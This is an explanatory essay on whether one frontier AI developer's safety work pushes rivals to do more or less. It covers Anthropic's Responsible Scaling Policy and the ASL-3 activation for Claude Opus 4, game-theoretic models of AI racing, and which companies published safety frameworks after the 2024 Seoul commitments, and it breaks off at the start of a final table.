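# Does one AI developer's safety investment lead its competitors to do more or less?

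## What does a race to the top in AI safety mean?

A race to the top in AI safety is competition in which one developer's stronger safety practice gives its rivals a reason to strengthen theirs. In the opposite case, a race to the bottom, developers weaken their safety practice to keep pace with each other. The competitors are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Anthropic is the main proponent of the race-to-the-top idea, and most of the evidence comes from its own conduct, so it is an interested party when it describes its influence.

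The worry about a race to the bottom starts from the fact that an AI developer would bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe its model caused. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which an AI model directly causes and which would not have happened without it. Suppose a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The developer would face lawsuits and a ruined reputation, but most of the people who fell ill would not be its customers, staff or shareholders. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that pays the full cost of a safeguard but receives only a fraction of the benefit will tend to spend less on it than the public would want.

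One careful company also cannot remove the danger alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a US Senate subcommittee that even if Anthropic and other responsible developers managed the risks of their own models, others might not (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). A developer's safety work may therefore matter as much for its effect on competitors as for its effect on the developer's own products.

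Safety investment covers whatever a developer gives up to lower these risks: staff, computing time, safeguards, delay, and the work of writing and publishing policies. The amount varies a great deal. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) estimated that he spent 10 to 20 percent of his time for three months on his company's policy, and that a co-founder spent half. He added that several teams, including security and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), had to increase hiring to meet the policy's later requirements.

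A developer that delays a release can lose a market. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and did not want to set off a race. He believed the delay had "real commercial consequences". This is his own estimate, and nobody can observe what Claude would have earned if Anthropic had released it earlier.

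Rivals can read a published policy the day it appears, but they may never learn how much computing time a competitor uses for safety tests. So "safety leader" here means the developer doing the most safety work that rivals can see at a given time. That developer may not have the most capable model.

### How an if-then commitment works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the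 company would halt development.

Many frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place before work continues. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents them as a way to prepare for dangers that existing models did not yet pose, without slowing development more than necessary. The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a complete example.

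The rule came from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model crosses the policy's CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model over the threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which means that the deployed model must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and the company must protect the model's weights (its numerical parameters) against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

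Under the policy, Anthropic had to act as though a new model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic described the tests in the system card for Opus 4, the technical report that accompanies a model. In one test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had ordinary internet resources, and another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic calculated the model's "uplift" by dividing the Claude group's average score by the control group's. Anthropic estimated in its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would increase it significantly. The control group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, for an uplift of 2.53. Claude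 Sonnet 4, which was released alongside Opus 4, had an uplift of 1.70.

An uplift of 2.53 is below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The groups were small, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic itself regarded written plans as a much weaker proxy for real attacks, which also require materials and hands-on skill. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the route to a weapon. Anthropic therefore based its decision on its judgement of several tests.

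Anthropic then added classifiers, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). These are separate language models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to report ways around them. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, mentions more than 100 security controls for the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be easier to catch. Anthropic also checked that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4. It had not yet established that the model needed ASL-3, and it kept the option of removing the protections if further testing showed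 that it did not.

How binding such a promise is depends on what happens when the safeguards are late. In the first RSP, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would also act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

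### What Anthropic claimed

The race to the top is a further claim about what other companies do once they see this procedure, which does not itself involve rivals. Amodei made this claim before the RSP existed, telling the senators in July 2023 that the safety measures in Claude 2, though far from perfect, contributed to a "race to the top", and that Anthropic hoped others would raise the bar further.

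Two months later, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), "if adopted as a standard across frontier labs", might create a race to the top in which "competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems". The reasoning is that an RSP bars a developer from moving to a more dangerous class of model until it has the matching safeguards, so a developer that wants to move quickly has to develop those safeguards quickly. If all its rivals follow the same rule, the first to solve the safety problem can move ahead first.

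That argument applies only among developers that have already accepted the rule, and a company that adopts it alone may fall behind. The announcement contains no explanation of why a rival would adopt the rule, beyond the hope that the document would be useful inspiration. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Amodei described a looser process in which companies and countries improve on each other's frameworks, and governments turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes.

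By 2026 the condition had become the prediction. Anthropic (2026), introducing a rewritten RSP, recalled a hope that the announcement of the first one would itself encourage other companies to introduce similar policies. This was part of what the company called its theory of change, an account of how the RSP was meant to influence the world. It had four parts:

1. *An internal forcing function.* By making safeguards a requirement for training and launching models, the RSP would push Anthropic's own staff to build them faster.
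2. *A race to the top.* Other developers would adopt similar policies, which might in time become voluntary industry standards or inform laws.
3. *Consensus about risks.* When a model reached a dangerous threshold, Anthropic would install its own safeguards and use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act.
4. *Later cooperation with governments.* Some safeguards for very capable models, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be beyond any single company. Anthropic hoped that by then the dangers would be plain enough for governments to coordinate.

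Anthropic wrote this list two and a half years after the event, in a post that also judged some parts successful and others not. But its 2023 statements already contained the first two parts. At the summit, for instance, Amodei advised other companies to delay training and product launches if they missed safety deadlines, which is the forcing function in practice.

The parts need separate evidence. If the RSP made Anthropic build better classifiers, that supports the first part but isn't evidence about how OpenAI responded. If a government copies an RSP into law, every developer may change what it does without responding to another developer.

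### What the claim predicts

A race to the top requires a rival to put more effort into safety than it would have if the leader had not acted, an effect also known as crowding in. If *R*(1) is the rival's safety effort after the leader acts and *R*(0) is its effort in the counterfactual where the leader does not act, then *R*(1) must be greater than *R*(0). The increase must also come from the rival's incentives, and the extra effort must go into safeguards and safety practice as well as documents.

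In the strong version of the claim, which Amodei's words to the Senate suggest, rivals go beyond the leader on safety and the leader has to respond. In a weaker version, rivals only catch up, though one round of copying is barely a race. In either version, every developer could improve and all could still fall short of adequate safety.

The first RSP also contained a small provision against a race to the bottom. Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do without it, so a safeguard might lapse once dangerous information became widely available elsewhere. But Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from that comparison, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. The policy has since changed, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

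A rival that watches the leader adopt a costly safeguard can respond in five ways.

- *Copying in substance.* The rival changes what it does. It runs comparable tests, builds comparable safeguards and accepts that a model may have to wait for them.
- *Copying in form only.* The rival publishes a similar document, but with thresholds so high or wording so loose that its plans stay as they were.
- *No response.* The rival does what it would have done anyway. This can include publishing a framework it had already planned, which from outside looks just like copying.
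- *Free-riding.* The rival does less because it benefits from the leader's work. It might cut its own safety research and wait for the leader's results, or count on the leader's good conduct to keep regulators calm.
- *Open opposition.* The rival publicly rejects the practice, for example by arguing that the risk is imaginary or by lobbying against a law that would require the safeguard.

One company can do several of these at once, for example by matching the leader's protections against biological weapons while opposing legislation. It is also easy to wrongly accuse a company of free-riding. Anthropic published its ASL-3 report partly so that other developers could build similar protections. A rival that uses the report may spend less than Anthropic did and still end up with a safer model than it would otherwise have had. The rival is free-riding only if it does less on safety than it would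 have done without the leader.

### Four things to ask of any case

Nobody observes *R*(0). We can observe only that a leader acted and a rival acted later, which is consistent with crowding in, with no response, and with something else having moved both companies. Several events in 2023 and 2024 could have moved both. Seven leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, two months before the RSP, and Anthropic acknowledged that the RSP's requirements for its existing models overlapped significantly with them. According to METR, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A company that published one afterwards may have done so to keep that promise to governments. But governments may have asked for frameworks because one already existed, in which case the leader had an indirect effect. Four questions help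 to sort such cases.

Timing comes first because it is the easiest to check. It covers whether the rival moved after the leader and when the rival's work began. Publication dates can mislead. If Anthropic's leadership needed three months to write its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a rival's framework published a few weeks after the leader's was probably already in draft when the leader's came out. The leader may also be following someone else. Anthropic credited the idea of an RSP to ARC Evals, which later became METR.

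It is hard to show that a leading developer's safety investment caused a rival to change its own. Good evidence would be internal records, or testimony from people who took part in the rival's decision and have no stake in the answer. It also helps to compare companies that face the same government pressure but differ in their exposure to the leader, for instance because only some of them compete with it for customers or staff.

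One can judge whether a rival's framework has substance by comparing it with the Opus 4 example and looking for a capability threshold, a test that could show a model has crossed it, a safeguard that places a burden on the developer, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks, so three companies had published a framework without one.

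Persistence is whether a developer keeps following a practice once it conflicts with the developer's commercial interests, for example when a model is finished but its safeguards are not, or when a competitor has just released something better. A new framework can be in place for a long time before such a conflict arises. When Anthropic published the RSP, it placed its own models at ASL-2 and assured customers that the policy would not disrupt its products. It first released a model under ASL-3 protections 20 months later.

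## When would a rival respond by doing more, and when by doing less?

A rival has a reason to do more safety work if the leader's safety work makes the rival's own more worthwhile. Economists call the two companies' efforts strategic complements in this case, and the result is crowding in. If the leader's work makes the rival's less worthwhile, the efforts are strategic substitutes, and the rival has a reason to free-ride by doing less.

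### A two-developer example

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let *s*ᵢ be developer *i*'s safety effort and *s*ⱼ its rival's. One more unit of effort brings developer *i* a benefit of *a* + (*k* − *f*)*s*ⱼ and costs it *c*·*s*ᵢ, where:

- *a* is the benefit it would get even if its rival did nothing, for example from avoiding lawsuits;
- *k* is the pressure of being compared with the rival, which grows as the rival does more;
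- *f* is the relief it gets from the rival's work, which also grows as the rival does more;
- *c* sets how quickly extra effort becomes expensive.

The developer adds effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. Its best response to the rival is therefore

*s*ᵢ = (*a* + (*k* − *f*)*s*ⱼ) / *c*

The slope of this line, β = (*k* − *f*)/*c*, is how much developer *i* changes its effort when its rival adds one unit. It is positive if the pressure of comparison outweighs the relief. The model assumes that β lies between −1 and 1, so that each reaction is smaller than the one before and the two companies' efforts settle at stable levels.

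Suppose the leader adds 1 unit of effort for its own reasons, perhaps because its staff have become more worried. If β is 0.5 (for instance with *k* = 3, *f* = 2 and *c* = 2), the rival adds 0.5. That puts pressure on the leader, which adds another 0.25, and the rival then adds 0.125. The leader's additions sum to 1/(1 − β²), or 1.33, and the rival's to β/(1 − β²), or 0.67.

Swapping the values of *k* and *f* makes β −0.5, so the rival cuts its effort by 0.5. The leader then adds 0.25 to make up for part of that cut, and the rival cuts a further 0.125.

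| Slope β | Leader | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.33 | +0.67 | +2.00 |
| 0 | +1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| −0.5 | +1.33 | −0.67 | +0.67 |

The rival's column shows the difference between what the rival does and what it would have done in the counterfactual. The leader's column is the same for both non-zero slopes, so you couldn't tell from the leader's behavior which kind of rival it has.

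In this model, free-riding never fully cancels the leader's contribution, because the total changes by 1/(1 − β), which is more than half a unit for any slope above −1. But total effort is a poor measure of safety if a catastrophe is most likely to come from the least careful developer. If that developer is the rival, the leader's extra work increases the danger when the slope is −0.5. A positive slope also magnifies cuts. If the leader does 1 unit less, a slope of 0.5 makes the total fall by 2.

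### Which safety work a rival would match

The slope need not be the same for all safety work. The case for a positive slope is clearest when the work fixes a failure that customers can see, such as a coding assistant deleting a user's files. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all then at OpenAI, describes the ordinary market mechanism in which customers who know how safe the competing products are will pay less for the less safe one. When one developer fixes the fault, its rival's product looks worse by comparison, so *k* is large. The fix doesn't protect the rival's customers, so *f* is close to zero.

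This mechanism depends on customers knowing how safe each developer's systems are. Askell and colleagues point out that customers cannot directly judge the safety of complex machine-learning systems, and that waiting for failures is a dangerous way to learn about rare and irreversible ones. Safety frameworks cover failures of this kind, so customers' comparisons should put the least pressure on developers to reduce those risks.

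Regulators could put some pressure on rivals to match a company's safety work. If one company publishes a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, an official can ask its competitors for their results, and those competitors can't easily claim that the test is impractical. Rivals are therefore likely to respond by doing more of any safety work that a regulator can compare across companies, but only if the regulator has some power or the companies expect it to get some.

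When developers share a catastrophic risk, a rival's response depends largely on what the leader's work protects. Safeguards on the leader's model don't change the danger from the rival's model, so they give the rival little reason to do more or less, and the slope is near zero. If the leader instead funds something that protects everyone, such as better detection of new pathogens, the rival's own precautions prevent less harm than before, and the slope is negative. The starting level of effort may be low in either case because, as Askell and colleagues note, a company cannot lose more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

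Published safety research also tends to lead a rival to do less safety work of its own, since it can use the results without repeating the work. However, the research may also lower *c*, the rival's cost of safeguards, which can lead it to install more of them.

### The race to the precipice

In the two-developer example, a rival matches the leader because other people compare them. A race can produce matching without any comparison. Precautions take time, so when one company slows down to take them, its competitor has less need to hurry and can take them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of such a race.

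In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions have no effect on the outcome. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety level do.

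A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*·*e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. It also loses ε/*n*, because disaster becomes more likely by ε in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The equilibrium is where the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

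If teams know their own capabilities, the weaker ones take more risk to make up for it. If everyone's capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it must cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut them. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a narrow lead leaves little room for safety. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

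| Teams, enmity and µ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team then rarely wins. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether private or public capabilities are safer depends on the enmity and on how much skill matters (µ), as the last two rows show.

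The paper describes the race to the bottom as a ratchet, in which each team trims its precautions in response to the others. The same payoffs can also lead teams to add precautions in response to each other. With two teams, no information and an enmity of 1, if one team becomes slightly safer than the equilibrium level, the other's best response is to raise its own safety by about 0.6 times as much, because it can now win while skipping fewer precautions. The same positive slope can therefore produce a race to the bottom or a race to the top, depending on whether the first change in safety is a cut or an increase.

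But in this model no team has a reason to go above the equilibrium level, because doing so lowers its expected payoff and makes it more likely to lose. Going higher would require a motive that the payoffs leave out, as did the extra unit of effort in the two-developer example. The model also has a single prize, a single round, and no customers or regulators. Frontier developers release one AI model after another and can react to what their competitors did last time.

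### Trust between competitors

Askell and colleagues ask what would make it rational for a company to develop AI responsibly when it is unsure whether its competitor will. They name five conditions that help:

- *High trust.* The company thinks it likely that the other will cooperate.
- *Shared upside.* Both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- *Low exposure.* A company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
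- *Low advantage.* A company that exploits a careful competitor does not gain much.
- *Shared downside.* Both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

An invented example shows how these work together. Suppose a company gets 4 if it and its competitor are both careful, 3 if it alone is careless, 2 if both are careless, and 0 if it alone is careful. If it believes its competitor will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* and being careless is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so being careful is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If a disaster becomes more likely when both are careless, so that this outcome is worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold falls to one-half. But if being the only careless company is worth 5 instead of 3, being careless is better whatever the value of *p*.

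Visible safety work can therefore matter apart from its technical value, because it gives a competitor evidence about *p*. Askell and colleagues write that trust tends to move in virtuous and vicious cycles, in which a company that shows more trust tends to receive more. They also expect cooperation to be harder between close front-runners, because each has more to gain by abandoning it.

They note in a footnote, however, that more trust makes a company less willing to cooperate in an anti-coordination game, where each player prefers to do the opposite of the other. This is the case of strategic substitutes, in which a company that is certain its competitor will deal with the problem has less reason to deal with it too.

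### Recent models of racing and restraint

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players each stick to safe or unsafe development. Safe players earn 59 on average against each other and 5.4 against an unsafe player. An unsafe player earns 121.6 against a safe one and 68 against another unsafe one, but loses everything with probability *p*. When *p* is below 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe, and when it is above 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those values, each player does best by matching the other. A failure hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game leaves out the shared harm that makes AI catastrophes a public concern.

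*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern when the harm is shared. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

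When risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint between equally advanced firms is not. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or hold back together, and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the equilibria where firms hold back, a leader may pause at some distance above the threshold, but a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. A leader's pause has therefore not necessarily failed if its competitor keeps racing, but the leader has to give up its lead before it finds out.

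In Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that can hide its newest capabilities for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong's model, knowledge of capabilities generally makes things worse. Much of the difference comes from timing. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other as they go, which is closer to how frontier developers compete.

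In the working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers what happens when a single company holds back. In Gan's setup, each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes into making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If they survive, each lab keeps a stake worth *B*, and one also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning the prize.

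When one of *N* otherwise equal labs slows down a little, the others also slow if the prize Π is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the stake *B*, and speed up if it is less. One lab's restraint improves the others' odds of winning, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with more than two labs, it also moves their odds closer to even, where an extra month's lead makes the most difference, and this gives them a reason to speed up. With two labs, the other one always slows. With three, the prize must be more than three times the stake for the others to slow, and with five, more than fifteen times. Gan's main scenario has three labs and a ratio of exactly three, so the rivals don't respond to a small slowdown, though they slow somewhat in response to a large one.

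Gan also asks what happens when safety research becomes more productive for every lab, as it might after a leader publishes a useful method. If research were 1.25 times as productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66 percent. These percentages come from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast. Fudenberg and Koh's result is more hopeful. In their model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, though it never rules out racing altogether.

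These papers mostly concern speed. Gan holds each lab's spending on safety fixed, and Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also takes the rate of safety learning as given. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, sets a racing country's safety level at 0.85 of the maximum. The papers help explain whether a rival would match a delay, but are much less useful for predicting whether it would match a new safeguard or a larger safety team.

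### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If AI developers were in this position, a rival would still do best by racing even if the leader held back, at least in a single round. People in the industry often describe their situation this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI's leading figures increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

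*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the race has different payoffs from a prisoner's dilemma. Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI or to pause, and each gets zero if both pause. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss if the AI destroys everyone, and *p* the chance that it does. Building while the other side pauses is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is worse than pausing too if *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 percent if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1 percent if *D* is 99 times *W*.

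Above the threshold the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. A leader's restraint can then change a rival's choice, if the rival believes it will last. The post argues that the heads of most Western frontier developers already take the risk seriously enough to be above the threshold, and cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. Whether that is high enough depends on how bad they think doom would be compared with how good winning would be, and the ratio of nine is the post's own judgement.

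Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for risks from advanced AI, raised a different objection in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025. He argued that too many players do not want to slow down at all. Some do not believe in the risks, and others may accept them for the chance of enormous success. If Anthropic withdrew from the race, he said, its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. Even if everyone who shared his concerns left the field, he expected only a slight slowdown, mostly because fewer people would be working on AI.

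Karnofsky is not a neutral judge of this. He is married to Anthropic's president, as he pointed out, and his argument supports the company's decision to compete.

The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that competitors might slow down a little if they felt less pressure, even if they would not stop. He added that the dilemma may have been real around 2019 to 2021, when there were fewer developers and their leaders were more anxious, and might have ended only as others entered. Karnofsky accepted that withdrawal would once have had a larger effect, but thought it would still have been moderate. When Wiblin suggested that some executives might be more worried in private than in public, Karnofsky replied that he had a fair idea of what the big players say in different settings, and that he would be very surprised if this were true of Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

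Some later events are hard to reconcile with his idea that hardly any competitor would even like to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all voiced support. But an executive risks little by endorsing a collective slowdown that has not begun, and the endorsements do not show that any of the three would slow down because Anthropic had.

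Karnofsky is sceptical about slowing down, but he expects rivals to match some kinds of safety work. He told Wiblin that a competitive developer can make safety measures cheap and practical enough for other companies to adopt. He also thought that a reputation for responsibility helps a company recruit, which puts pressure on its competitors to earn one too. In the two-developer example, these measures have a low *c* and a high *k*, while a long delay has a very high *c*. A rival that does not believe in the catastrophe is not reassured by the leader's efforts to prevent it, so its *f* is zero. It may still copy a cheap safeguard if its customers, staff or regulators ask why it has not.

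## Which companies published safety frameworks after the first one, and how quickly?

Eleven companies published a safety framework after Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI took 3 months and Google DeepMind took 8. Seven of the other nine published in February or March 2025, around the time of a Paris summit that most of them had accepted as a deadline. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025, including Anthropic, and the same twelve in December.

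### Dates of first publication

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the standard list. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* preserves part of a March 2026 copy, with dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These five are listed in order of first publication, so the other companies' positions give approximate dates for them. For example, G42 and Cohere come after Meta (3 February 2025) and before Microsoft (8 February). The last three companies come after Microsoft, and METR (2025) had counted all of them by March 2025.

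| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | Version 3.4, 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 (beta) | 3 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Magic | Between May 2024 and February 2025 | 8–17 | First version |
| NAVER | Between May 2024 and February 2025 | 8–17 | First version |
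| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 17 | Version 2, April 2026 |
| G42 | 3–8 February 2025 | 17 | First version |
| Cohere | 3–8 February 2025 | 17 | First version |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 17 | First version |
| Amazon | February or March 2025 | 17–18 | First version |
| xAI | February or March 2025 (draft) | 17–18 | Final version, August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | February or March 2025 | 17–18 | First version |

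The lags are differences between calendar months. If xAI's draft does not count as a framework, its lag is 23 months.

The last column is less certain for the smaller developers. "First version" means that METR's December 2025 list had no update for that company, and one may have appeared since. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gives the status of the largest developers' frameworks as of 3 June 2026. By then Meta had replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the longer Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control to the risks covered. xAI still had its August 2025 policy.

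Some companies revise their frameworks far more often than others. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, five of them from 2026. OpenAI had published only two versions of its Preparedness Framework by June 2026. In August it was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Revisions from 2026 are weaker evidence of voluntary effort, because California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January that year.

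### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NAVER, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks. In its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government allowed for this by asking companies to publish a framework "where they have not done so already".

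AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Its main requirements were:

- *Thresholds.* Each company would define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless it is adequately reduced. It would explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of situations that would cross it.
- *Safeguards.* It would set out how it would keep risks below the threshold, for instance by changing a model's behavior or protecting the weights of unreleased models.
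- *A limit on development and deployment.* It would continue only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all.
- *Publication.* It would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France was to host in February 2025.

The companies kept a good deal of freedom. They could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people would use the model, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed it. They would take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but each company would assess the remaining risk itself. They could change their approach if they publicly explained why. The commitments were voluntary, and the text includes no penalty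 for missing the deadline and assigns nobody to check compliance.

The text defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and its rules for models apply only to frontier AI. A company well behind the leaders could therefore publish a framework that placed no limits on any of its models, but it still had to publish one because every signatory had promised to.

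Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that they were NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Until then Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory. Magic had published a framework before joining, while NVIDIA published its own within about seven weeks after joining.

### How many kept the promise to publish

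By 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit, at least eight of the sixteen original signatories had a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NAVER, Meta, G42, Cohere and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI published theirs either in the last days before the summit or in the weeks after it, and xAI's was a draft. The remaining six had not published one.

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had published a summary of how it already governed AI, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts all eight as having broken the commitment. That is a fair reading, since the commitment asked for a framework focused on severe risks.

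Inflection, one of the six companies that had not published a framework, had implied that one was coming. In the UK government's announcement, co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the Paris summit.

Twelve is also a generous count, because it includes frameworks that leave out parts of what the companies promised. In a rough check based on METR's December 2025 comparison, only six of the twelve have capability thresholds and state conditions for halting both development and deployment. These are the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has neither the thresholds nor either halting condition, and concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. This check is somewhat stricter than the Seoul text, which did not require thresholds to be based on capabilities,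 but it treats a loosely worded condition for halting as equal to a firm one.

Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (NAVER from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Cohere from Canada).

The table below lists the eight signatories without a framework, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed.

| Company | Country | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework |
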